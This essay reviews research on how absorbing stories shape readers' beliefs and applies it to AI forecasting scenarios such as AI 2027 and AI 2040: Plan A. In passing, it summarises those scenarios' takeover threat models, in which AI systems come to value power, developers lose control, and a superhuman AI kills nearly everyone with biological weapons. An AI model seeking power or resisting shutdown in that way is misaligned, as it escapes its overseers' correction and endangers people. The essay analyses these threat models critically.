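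In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (May 2026), Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro of RAND proposed combining red teams and other structured techniques with numerical forecasting. This combination would at least produce probabilities that someone could later score.

### What arithmetic can and can't replace

Red teams and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) try to improve how analysts think, while the correction for coherence only adjusts the probabilities they give. So far, there is better evidence that the correction improves accuracy, though it comes mainly from an artificial problem. The evidence from real intelligence questions is disputed. One study found that a prediction market, which combines many analysts' forecasts, was much more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. But the reports often gave no probabilities, so other analysts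 had to estimate the probabilities they implied. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) found that those analysts' individual forecasts were as accurate as the market's.

In earlier research by Mandel and Alan Barnes, intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and an arithmetic adjustment that moved their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% corrected much of the error. A red team that made those analysts more cautious would have made their calibration worse.

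But no correction can add a possibility that nobody has thought of. Take the reader who gave the full story of the AI scenario a 30% chance and its main outcome, developers losing control, only 20%. The closest coherent answer is 25% for both. That obeys the conjunction rule but implies that developers could lose control only in the way the story describes. To fix that, she would have to think of other ways, and a good critic could help.

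## Do readers argue less with a story that absorbs them?

Devil's advocates and red teams are told to raise objections, but readers also think of some on their own. Doing this silently while reading or listening is called counterarguing. A reader of the four-step AI scenario might wonder why such a valuable lab has such poor security. Many psychologists think she will counterargue less if the story absorbs her. The evidence suggests that this effect is small and varies with the audience. The evidence is even weaker on whether absorption changes how probable she thinks the events are.

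### Measuring absorption

Transportation means being absorbed in a story, with attention, feeling and imagery focused on it. The psychologist Richard Gerrig introduced the idea in 1993, comparing a reader to a traveler who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it and comes back slightly changed.

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed a way to measure how absorbed readers are in a story. After finishing the story, readers rate 15 statements on a seven-point scale, for a total between 15 and 105. Eleven are general, such as whether the story affected them emotionally or their mind wandered (which lowers the score). The other four concern how vividly they pictured particular characters or objects.

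Most of Green and Brock's experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story adapted from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl named Katie to death in a shopping mall. To check that gripping stories scored higher on the scale than dull ones, they wrote a version of the same length in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. Students' average score was 74 for the murder story and 62 for the clown story.

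Their scale is still the usual measure, but it gives only one overall score. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes later research in which people's attention varied during film excerpts and was most focused at suspenseful moments. Someone reading a long scenario might be absorbed by the theft of the model and skeptical again a few pages later.

### The search for false notes

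Researchers usually measured counterarguing by asking people to list their thoughts and counting those for and against the message. This didn't work for the story "Murder at the Mall", because students wrote reactions such as "Horrifying" that were neither. Green and Brock therefore invented a task they called "Pinocchio circling". In their second experiment, 69 students read the story, answered questions about it, and then circled every false note, meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense.

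The more absorbed half of the students drew 4.1 circles on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half. The students' general liking for hard thinking, measured separately, made no difference to the number they drew.

This is the best-known evidence that absorbed readers object less, but it is indirect. The students looked for false notes after reading, so the task didn't measure their objections during reading. The influence could also run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing implausible details will find it harder to become absorbed. More objections also didn't necessarily mean better judgment, because the story was based on real events and some of the passages that the less absorbed students rejected may well have been true.

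Green and Brock also asked about beliefs that the story implied but didn't state. Two questions were close to probability judgments: how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States, and how often this happens at an Ohio mall. Each had eight possible answers, from rare to frequent. In all three experiments with this story, readers who were more absorbed thought such killings were more frequent, but the difference was only about one step on the two questions combined. The researchers didn't compare the answers with real crime figures, so we can't tell which readers were more accurate.

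### Which links have researchers tested?

The theory is that a reader absorbed in a story raises fewer objections and therefore accepts more of what the story implies. Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers are less aware of facts that contradict the story and are reluctant to interrupt it to criticize. They also draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and must make an effort to disbelieve it.

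Absorption could also change beliefs without reducing objections. Vivid images may make the events feel like readers' own experience, and direct experience strongly shapes attitudes. Readers may also become attached to the characters and adopt their views. Green and Brock tested whether liking Katie and her sister explained the link between absorption and beliefs, and found signs of this for only one belief, that crime doesn't pay. Green and Appel describe other possibilities, including that a story reminds people of events in their own lives that seem to confirm it. They also cite a 2023 study in which people who were more absorbed thought more about themselves and the real world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that absorbed readers lose touch with real-world facts.

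To show that absorption causes any of this, researchers have to change how absorbed people are. Green and Brock tried to reduce absorption in "Murder at the Mall" by telling some students to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader. The task had little effect, and several students said they had tried but got too caught up in the story to do it.

The same instruction worked in their fourth experiment, which used a milder three-page story about a starving boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe. Students who looked for difficult words averaged 59 on absorption, compared with 64 for those who read normally. They also agreed slightly less with beliefs that fit the story, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.86. Students who had not read the story averaged 4.50.

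This is evidence that absorption affects beliefs, but it has two weaknesses. First, students who looked for difficult words did a little worse on a quiz about the plot, and the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for quiz scores. It remained significant after a second adjustment, for how many story elements students mentioned in their thoughts. Second, many of the beliefs were about values, such as whether people should lay down their lives for their best friends. A reader could change her mind about that without changing any estimate of what will happen.

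The evidence is weaker that absorption changes beliefs by leading readers to find fewer false notes. The link between absorption and false notes is only a correlation, and Green and Brock had too few students to test whether finding fewer false notes explained the change in beliefs. Later research has mostly not settled this. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, point out that most studies measure absorption and counterarguing in the same questionnaire, so they can't show which came first.

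### Do stories change beliefs more than other messages do?

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated the size of these effects. Their findings on beliefs seem to disagree, largely because they make different comparisons. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) compared more absorbed people with less absorbed ones, using 132 results from 76 articles. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) estimated the effect of encountering a story at all, using data from 7,376 people for beliefs. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) did the same for films, television and radio dramas. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared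 a story with another kind of message, such as a brochure that lists reasons.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Laer and colleagues | More absorbed or less absorbed (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Braddock and Dillard | Story or no story (correlation) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Story or no relevant message (standard deviations) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
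| Oschatz and Marker | Story or other message (standard deviations) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The top two rows give correlations, and the bottom two give the difference between groups in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the second and third rows give similar results for beliefs. With a difference of that size, the average person who had encountered the story would hold the belief more strongly than about 64% of those who hadn't. With a difference of 0.02, the figure would be 51%.

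Stories therefore do change beliefs, but Oschatz and Marker found no sign that they do so better than other messages. Stories were better at changing attitudes (how favorably people view something) and intentions (what people plan to do). A probability judgment is a belief, so a dry report making the same claims might do as much as the four-step scenario to raise a reader's estimate of the chance that developers will lose control of a model. The scenario might still make the reader feel more strongly about the danger or be more willing to act.

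That conclusion is tentative. The immediate result for beliefs comes from only five studies, and the data are compatible with effects from a small disadvantage for stories (−0.12) to a small advantage (0.17). When researchers asked again, about two months later on average, the estimate was 0.11, with even more uncertainty. Almost all the studies were about health, and the analysis didn't separate probability judgments from other beliefs.

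Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for dramas on any outcome in a smaller set of 14 comparisons with other messages that had equivalent content. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, links stories to changes in intentions, and statistics to changes in beliefs and attitudes.

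The meta-analyses give only modest support to the idea that absorption changes beliefs by reducing objections. In the analysis by van Laer and colleagues, absorption correlated 0.57 with feelings that fit the story but only −0.20 with critical thoughts. They had too little data to test whether critical thoughts explained the changes in belief. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined experiments that compared stories with other messages. Stories produced less counterarguing, but the correlation was just −0.13, and results varied a lot between experiments.

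Absorption also explained only about 0.01 of the 0.14 standard deviation advantage in persuasiveness that Oschatz and Marker found for stories. They warn that this figure is uncertain because few studies had measured absorption.

Evidence on written stories, the kind most relevant to AI scenarios, is contradictory. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, found that audio and video stories were persuasive but printed ones had no significant effect. In Oschatz and Marker's data, printed stories had the larger immediate advantage (0.23, versus 0.08 for audio and video), although the difference could be due to chance.

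### One story, three audiences

Averages can also hide results that go in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues gave the same two messages about childcare in the United States to three groups. One was a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find good, affordable childcare. The other was a 521-word argument for the same policies, without characters. Readers rated their absorption and counterarguing from 1 to 7. The table gives average scores for the story first and the plain message second.

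| Readers | Absorption | Counterarguing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,747 U.S. adults | 5.07 and 5.21 | 3.05 and 2.83 |
| 297 state legislators | 4.81 and 4.82 | 3.45 and 2.93 |
| 500 users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies | 5.30 and 4.95 | 2.63 and 2.73 |

U.S. adults found the story slightly less absorbing than the plain message and raised more objections to it. Legislators also objected more to the story. Only the Prolific users found the story more absorbing, but they didn't object to it significantly less.

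The effects on opinion were just as inconsistent. Among adults who had opposed the childcare policies, the story increased support more than the plain message did, even though adults in general had argued with the story more. Among legislators, the story reduced willingness to promote the policies, apparently because of Republicans who already opposed them. In all three groups, people who counterargued more supported the policies less, but that could be because opponents of a policy argue with messages in favor of it.

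Xu and colleagues think differences between the groups are the most likely explanation, since the messages and questions were identical. They can't rule out timing, because the Prolific users took part in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many schools and childcare centers. Most research on stories relies on students or on volunteers from websites like Prolific, so the standard theory may describe those people better than it describes the public or politicians. The audience for AI scenarios includes legislators who would have to fund a policy and AI researchers whose work a scenario criticizes, and they have more reason to argue with the scenario than a student reading for course credit.

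### Would a long AI scenario have the same effect?

None of these studies measured absorption in a long AI scenario, and such scenarios differ from the stories tested in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect.

A scenario that takes several evenings to read is longer than the texts in these studies. People in the childcare studies typically spent less than two minutes on the message, and the stories for which Green and Brock report absorption scores were 3 to 20 pages long. A longer story is not necessarily more absorbing. Two 20-page stories, about a kidnapping prank and a clever detective, scored about 60, roughly the same as the three-page story about the boy and his dog and well below the nine-page story about a murder. These were different stories read by different students, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. Someone who reads a scenario over several evenings also has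 time between sittings to think of objections.

Absorption may even help a reader think of alternatives. On Green and Brock's scale, a reader gets a higher absorption score if she agrees that she thought of ways the story could have turned out differently. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, explaining a plausible alternative outcome removed most of the bias that came from explaining only one outcome. An absorbed reader who imagines the security team stopping the theft is doing something similar, although she may be hoping for that ending without judging how likely it is.

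Charts and footnotes could also make a story either more or less absorbing. Green and Appel report that scrambling the order of a story's parts makes it less absorbing, and van Laer and colleagues found that readers who pay closer attention are more absorbed. A footnote that sends readers to a technical appendix might therefore interrupt their absorption, and it gives them something specific to dispute. But stories are also more absorbing when their events seem like they could really happen (a correlation of 0.27), and a chart of computing power may make a scenario seem more realistic even to readers who never examine the chart.

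Forecasters are also more open than storytellers about what they want readers to believe. According to Oschatz and Marker, stories may reduce counterarguing partly because absorbed people don't notice that anyone is trying to persuade them. "Murder at the Mall" contained no argument that malls are dangerous. When a scenario is presented as a prediction, the reader has a reason to ask whether it is right, and if it is about her own future, she may care enough to evaluate it carefully.

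Many AI scenarios have few human characters and mostly describe the actions of companies, governments and AI systems. Van Laer and colleagues found that stories with characters readers can identify with are more absorbing, though the correlation was only 0.20. If attachment to characters is an important part of how stories persuade, it probably plays a smaller role in these scenarios. However, an AI system with a name and goals may also serve as a character.

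Stories may absorb experts too. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), readers who already knew about a story's subject, such as American college fraternities, were more absorbed than others. Similarly, an AI researcher may find it easier than a layperson to picture a lab automating its own work. Green and Appel think prior knowledge has this effect only when a reader's experience agrees with the story, and that a reader whose experience contradicts it may become critical instead. A scenario could therefore absorb experts who already share its assumptions and irritate those who don't.

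Researchers could test this by giving one group the four-step scenario as a story and another the same steps as a plain report. Readers would note objections as they read, then estimate the probability of the full story and of the main outcome. If the theory is right, the story should produce fewer objections and higher estimates, especially among the most absorbed readers. To learn whether having fewer objections caused the higher estimates, the researchers would also have to prompt some story readers to object and see whether their estimates fell.

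## Can warnings, labels or a rival story restore critical reading?

If an absorbing story leads readers to raise fewer objections, an intervention before, during or after reading might help them raise more. In experiments, labels and general warnings have done little. Prompting readers to look for errors throughout a story has worked better, though mainly against false factual claims. The evidence for giving readers a rival story is mostly indirect.

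### Labels and warnings before reading

A forewarning tells people before they start reading that the writer wants to persuade them. Oschatz and Marker explain that people who feel pressure to change their minds tend to resist it, usually by thinking of counterarguments. This reaction is called reactance. In theory, a forewarning should prompt the same resistance to a story. But a reader resisting pressure may reject a sound forecast as readily as a bad one.

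Readers can learn from a fact or fiction label whether a story's events happened, but not what the writer wants. Green and Brock tested these labels in all four of their experiments. Some students read that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report, and others read that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. The label did not affect how absorbed they were and had no consistent effect on their beliefs. In one experiment, a third group read that the story was a doctor's dream, and it absorbed and persuaded them about as much as it did the other groups.

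In each of the first three experiments, about a third of the students could not correctly identify the label afterward, although in two of those experiments it appeared on every page. In the fourth, which used the story of the boy and his dog, students had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they began and then check their answer. Only 11 of 165 misidentified the label at the end, but it still made no difference.

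Ignoring the label may have been reasonable, because fiction can contain accurate information about the world. Appel and Malečkar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, tested a harsher label. They told some readers that a story was a fake, meaning that its author had passed off invented events as true. Among 186 participants, the story changed beliefs whether it was labeled nonfiction, fiction or fake. The fake label weakened this effect somewhat, apparently because readers became less absorbed than they did when the story was labeled fiction. The difference in effect between the nonfiction and fake labels was larger among people who enjoy hard thinking.

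None of these labels told readers that they were about to read a forecast. An AI scenario is neither a report nor a fake, since its writers usually think that something like it could happen. Cues inside the story may also matter more than a label outside it. Appel and Mara (2013), in *The Persuasive Influence of a Fictional Character's Trustworthiness*, found that readers were more willing to save fuel when a trustworthy character introduced the idea. A sensible-sounding engineer in a scenario might similarly influence readers more than a disclaimer on the first page.

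Some stories don't persuade people. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series full of government conspiracies, did not increase belief in conspiracy theories among British or Belgian viewers, although they enjoyed it. A warning would have had nothing to correct in those viewers and might have made them doubt things that were true.

### Looking for errors while reading

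Readers sometimes pick up false facts from fiction and later give them as answers to general knowledge questions, even when the facts contradict things most people know. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tested ways to prevent this. Warning students that the stories contained errors did not help. They then warned everyone and made some of the stories easier to read, to leave students more attention for checking, but this did not help either.

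In the third experiment, students pressed a key each time they noticed an error. They then repeated fewer of the errors on the test, but still some. About 5% of the errors that readers had flagged still turned up in their answers, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013) on the blog OnFiction. Marsh and Fazio concluded that readers don't check fiction for accuracy on their own, but can do so if something keeps reminding them.

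Marking the errors for readers may not be a good substitute. *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) found that it could make readers more likely to repeat the errors later.

A reader of the four-step AI scenario could stop after each step and look for mistakes. She might catch a false claim about computer chips, but nobody can look up whether a government will order a race to continue. She would do better to write down, at each stop, the probability that all the steps so far will happen.

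### Does the story outlast the label?

Even a warning that works at first may wear off. In what psychologists call the "sleeper effect", a message becomes more persuasive over time, usually because people forget their reason for doubting it or stop connecting that reason with the message. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) separate this from the weaker "relative sleeper effect", in which people gradually stop distinguishing between trusted and distrusted sources, but neither source becomes more persuasive than it was at first.

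Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested for the stronger effect in 81 people in Germany. Most read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping that turns out to be a prank. Its characters make eight true claims and eight false ones, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The rest read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated the claims soon after reading, and half two weeks later. The table shows how far the kidnapping story moved people's answers on a nine-point scale, compared with the unrelated story. Negative numbers mean less agreement with the truth, or less certainty.

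| | Soon after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth, after false claims | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Agreement with the truth, after true claims | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Certainty, after false claims | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Certainty, after true claims | +0.38 | +0.12 |

The gap in agreement between true and false claims grew from 0.34 points to 0.76, a statistically significant increase. But part of the increase came from true claims, and the change for false claims alone, 0.27 points, is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The change in certainty over time was not statistically significant either.

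Appel and Richter also did not test whether people had forgotten that the claims came from fiction. They suggest reminding readers of the source just before they answer, which should remove the effect if forgetting causes it. They cite a 2003 study in which people could usually trace information back to a story soon after reading it, but were less accurate later.

Later work has not settled whether the effects of stories grow over time. *Stories in Action*, a 2023 review, says that they may grow over a week or two, but the evidence it describes is the same kidnapping experiment. In Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis, the advantage of stories over other messages hardly changed, from 0.14 standard deviations immediately to 0.16 later. Stories and other messages could both have gained or lost influence, so this is not a failed replication. A direct replication with several hundred people would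 be more informative.

Appel and Richter describe another experiment, which tested something closer to a judgment of probability. In 1994, Gibson and Zillmann compared how accurate statistics about the consequences of carjackings and descriptions of individual cases influenced people's impressions. The descriptions distorted those impressions more a week later than they had at first. If AI scenarios work the same way, a reader might remember the stolen model long after forgetting that the writer gave the full story a 3% chance.

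The effect of warnings about false news may fade in a similar way. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that the warnings help briefly, but readers' political bias returns with time. A reader who wants to use a scenario months later could write down her estimates and doubts when she finishes it, then reread them instead of relying on memory.

### Corrections that supply another cause

False information often keeps influencing people after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people build a mental model of how events fit together. A bare denial removes a cause from the model without replacing it, so people may go back to the discredited cause because it is the only one they have. A correction that supplies another cause should therefore work better. Niedermeier explained the murder-mystery results in much the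 same way.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) also predicts that readers who learn early that a source is unreliable will take this into account while building the model, whereas those who learn it later will store it as a separate memory, which then loses its connection with the model. If so, a critic's doubts about a scenario's sources would do more good before the story than after it. Green and Brock's labels came before the story and still failed, but labelling a story "fiction" doesn't tell readers that its source is unreliable.

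Corrections work differently for a forecast, because its events haven't happened yet. In a murder mystery, someone is dead, so a reader who rules out one suspect needs another. A reader of the AI scenario who decides that nobody will steal the model doesn't need another explanation for developers losing control, because they haven't lost it. She may find it easier to drop a cause, but she may also wrongly drop the main outcome with it.

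The replacement probably doesn't have to be a story. *You don't have to tell a story!* compared corrections written as stories with plain ones and concluded that the story form isn't necessary. In one of its experiments, with 776 people, both kinds explained why a common belief was wrong. If a rival scenario helps readers more than a short critique does, the reason is more likely to be the alternative it describes than its story form.

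*What if two involving stories contradict each other?* reports an online survey in which 840 people read a text for or against a position on a social issue and, two weeks later, a text taking the opposite side. How much their attitudes changed depended partly on how easily they generally become absorbed in stories, and their involvement in the texts seemed to explain this. A rival story may therefore affect some readers much more than others. But the survey measured attitudes, so a large change could mean either that the second text corrected the first or that it simply persuaded people in turn.

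In Hirt and Markman's study, baseball fans became less biased after explaining how a second plausible team could win. These fans were at least making a forecast, but they wrote the second explanation themselves, while readers of a rival scenario are only given one.

### Retelling a scenario with one assumption changed

A red-team retelling keeps a scenario's starting point, changes one assumption and follows the consequences, so readers can see how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a critic retells the four-step scenario with better security, so that nobody steals the model. The lab still automates its research, fears its rivals and releases systems it has barely tested. Developers might lose control almost as often as before. If so, the retelling would show that the theft makes the story more dramatic without adding much risk.

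The response to *AI 2027* by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes close to this method. He wrote an essay rather than a rewritten story, but in it he considers what would follow if defenders were stronger. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, shared it on the forum LessWrong in July 2025 as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the scenario's darker ending, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin changes the assumption that people would be almost defenseless. He argues that such an attack is far from certain to succeed, considers whether combining it with other attacks would help the AI, and makes similar arguments about hacking and superhuman persuasion.

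*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* goes through the scenario line by line without retelling it, quoting dated events and giving the critic's objections. For example, in the scenario, most of the staff at the leading AI company can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027. The critic finds this fairly plausible but would place it decades later. The critic also doubts that the White House could set up an oversight committee within a month.

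A list like this is quicker to write and easier to check. For example, when the critic doubted that stealing a model would give terrorists much more control over it, commenters pointed out that people with a copy can easily retrain it. But readers can't always tell from a list how an objection, if right, would change later events. A slower committee might change very little, while a delay of decades in automating research would change almost everything after it.

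*When Decades Become Days* offers better assumptions to change in a retelling, because it looks for the ones that *AI 2027* depends on most. One is that AI can become superhuman at almost everything inside the lab, with little feedback from the outside world. The essay contrasts this with Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo didn't discover that its idle cars honked at one another at night until it had rented a parking lot in San Francisco. In a retelling where AI systems also needed years of practical use, governments and the public would see many more of their mistakes before any system became superhuman.

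Another assumption is that AI eventually makes AI research 2,500 times faster. The essay shows how smaller gains could multiply to reach that figure: choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, avoiding bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less computing power per experiment (10 × 5 × 2 × 25). Without the saving in computing power, research would be 100 times faster, and a decade of progress would take about five weeks instead of a day and a half. People might then have time for a few meetings, but progress would still be extremely fast. A retelling that changed only this number would probably reassure readers less than one that required practical experience.

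These critiques show how to question a scenario, but they don't measure how they affect readers' estimates. A retelling is also a detailed story, so readers can overrate it for the same reasons as the original. *AI 2027* has two endings, one much better for humanity than the other, but AI advances extremely fast in both. A reader who compares them may think hard about what governments should do and never question the speed.

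## How do published AI scenarios signal their own uncertainty?

*AI 2027* and its related material state in several places that events were not expected to follow its exact story. But the title gives a single year, and much of the discussion of uncertainty is in footnotes, supplements, interviews and notes added later. Other scenarios are labeled "not a prediction" or tell several stories at once. When any of these scenarios gives a probability, it is usually for something other than the full story.

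### The year in the title

In the foreword to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call the story their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". They compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. In the first footnote, attached to "best guess", they explain that the story shows roughly their mode (the single most likely date) and that their medians (the dates by which they thought an event was 50% likely to have happened) were later.

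The gap between a mode and a median can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives the arrival of superhuman AI a 6% chance in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 48% over later years and "never". Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030. She gives it only a 21% chance of happening by the end of 2027, so if she set a story in that year, she would think there was a 79% chance that real events would be slower.

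*AI 2027* centers its story on a year earlier than any of its authors' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly everything people can. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business executives, reports that when the scenario was finished, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, answers "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast. The team kept the story centered on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying.

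Another co-author, Eli Lifland, gave more of the history in August 2026 in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He said the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The date started as Kokotajlo's median and ended up as roughly the team's mode.

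AI 2027 added a paragraph to its foreword on November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication, "to prevent misunderstandings". The paragraph, which also links to newer forecasts, says the authors don't know when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Readers can now learn this before the story starts, without opening a footnote.

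The foreword to a PDF edition from July 2025 has no such paragraph. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that "much of this is guesswork" and call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. The admission is honest, but without their median forecasts, a reader can't tell whether to expect things to happen sooner or later than in the story.

### Why they wrote in so much detail

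Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He knew that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he thought a concrete story was still worthwhile because it gives other people something definite to disagree with and helps those who agree decide what to work on. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that writing out the whole picture made them notice questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

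Lifland also said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read it to the end. That may be a good reason to write one if people are ignoring a serious danger. But plausibility bias works in much the same way, so the realism that attracts readers may also lead them to overestimate how likely the story is.

The authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as whether the AI systems would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. They then had to fill in many details they considered unlikely, including what the AI systems would want. In the story, the systems come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power. Lifland recalled giving this a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%". It was the most likely of several hypotheses the authors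 had listed, but none of them was likely. Under the conjunction rule, this detail alone limits the probability of the full story to 20%.

Choosing the most likely event at every point would have made the scenario unusually quiet. Lifland imagined that each month has a 3% chance of something very strange happening. A writer who always picks the likelier option would never include a strange event, even though the chance of five years passing without one is only 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%.

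AI 2027 includes some dramatic events to avoid suggesting a future without surprises, and Lifland thinks it should perhaps have included more. But any particular strange event is very unlikely, so critics can easily attack it. A reader may be right to dismiss one of these events and still be wrong to expect no surprises.

### Numbers beside the story

The scenario's website shows numerical forecasts in a panel beside the text, which change as the story moves on. The PDF instead has a small chart at the start of each chapter. These numbers describe the imagined world at that date, such as how capable its AI systems are. They aren't estimates of how likely the real world is to look like that.

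Some of the notes could cause the same confusion. In one, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The 65% is a test score rather than a probability, and they give no range around it. But precise forecasts are easy to check. They also predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and the best score was 74.5%, according to Hamamoto.

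Readers can find more about the authors' doubts in the supplements, one of which covers how quickly AI systems become able to do longer tasks, measured by how long the tasks take people. Lifland told AXRP that the original model used a 45% chance of exponential growth in task length, a 45% chance of faster growth and a 10% chance of slower growth. Faster growth means that each doubling takes less additional computing power and algorithmic progress than the one before. The early dates in the story depend heavily on faster growth, and Lifland had raised its probability from 45% to 90% by the time of the interview.

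Some supplements shaped the scenario more than others. The team finished most of its work on computing power early and used the results directly in the scenario. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how quickly superintelligence would follow, came later and mostly explained reasoning the team had already used. Readers therefore can't assume that the scenario was calculated from these forecasts.

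Lifland thinks that if AI automates coding early, superintelligence is likely to follow quickly, because early automation would show that progress takes less computing power and fewer new ideas than expected. A reader who multiplied the overall chances of each, as if they were independent, would therefore get too low a chance of both.

*AI 2027* marks one change in confidence within the story, in a box just before the 2027 chapters that says the forecasters' uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. A separate page of the website, AI Futures Project's *About Us*, is more specific. It describes a four-hour game in which players act out the development of AGI, starting in April 2027 of the story because this is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then a company has built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen it. Superintelligence,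 the vote on whether to slow down and both endings come later.

### What the two endings show

The AI 2027 team finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they added it partly to show what success might look like and which decisions would lead to it, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

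AI 2027 has two endings, and its team considered the race ending more likely. They learned something about the other ending's chances by writing it. For a while they tried to write a good outcome that didn't depend on two or three months being enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't find one in which governments behaved realistically. In the published version, the delay is short and the safety work turns out to be good enough, partly through luck.

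Two endings are better than one for showing that the future is open, but a reader choosing between two buttons may assume that the outcomes are equally likely or that there are no others. Results from the game, which the AI Futures Project had run more than 30 times, give a better idea of the range. In some games the AI followed human intentions, and in others it was misaligned. Sometimes one country invaded Taiwan, and a few games ended in a world war. The results show how much can change after April 2027, but they aren't probabilities, because every game began from the authors' own premises.

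The team also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. These offers are a sign that the authors took the possibility of being wrong seriously, but a reader can't use them to estimate how likely the story is.

### A recommendation that contains predictions

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The authors write in bold type that it is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and add that it isn't their best guess about the future. The group explains in its launch post that this is also why it chose the name Plan A.

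The label has an important exception. Governments adopting the plan is a recommendation, but the effects that follow are predictions. Readers therefore have to judge whether the 2029 agreement would be a good idea, and whether the economy would grow by about 50% in 2032. Some events are hard to classify, such as people beginning in 2040 to hand control to AI systems that they could no longer shut down. The label doesn't settle whether this is meant as the best possible outcome or just the best one considered realistic.

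The 2040 in the title is the year superintelligence arrives *if* governments agree to delay it, though a reader could also mistake it for a late forecast. Without the agreement, AI research becomes fully automated in 2030 in the scenario. The team chose that year much as it chose 2027. According to Hamamoto, 2030 was roughly lead author Thomas Larsen's median when work on the scenario started. Using different authors' dates also let the team spread its scenarios across its range of uncertainty.

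The launch post calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for". Numerical estimates appear only in a supplement that compares the plan with alternatives, including Plan D, in which companies race at nearly full speed. The table shows some of the estimates that Hamamoto reports from the supplement. The first column gives the range among five authors, and the other two give Lifland's estimates for what happens if the United States attempts the plan starting in early 2029.

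| | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover, if attempted | Chance of a great future, if attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (verified slowdown) | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| Plan D (race) | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The authors' longest and most detailed story is about a plan they think governments probably won't adopt. All five considered Plan D the most likely path. In a summary for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox report a somewhat higher range for Plan A, 5–20%. Their range may be higher because it is for Plan A "or something like it", a looser description that covers more futures.

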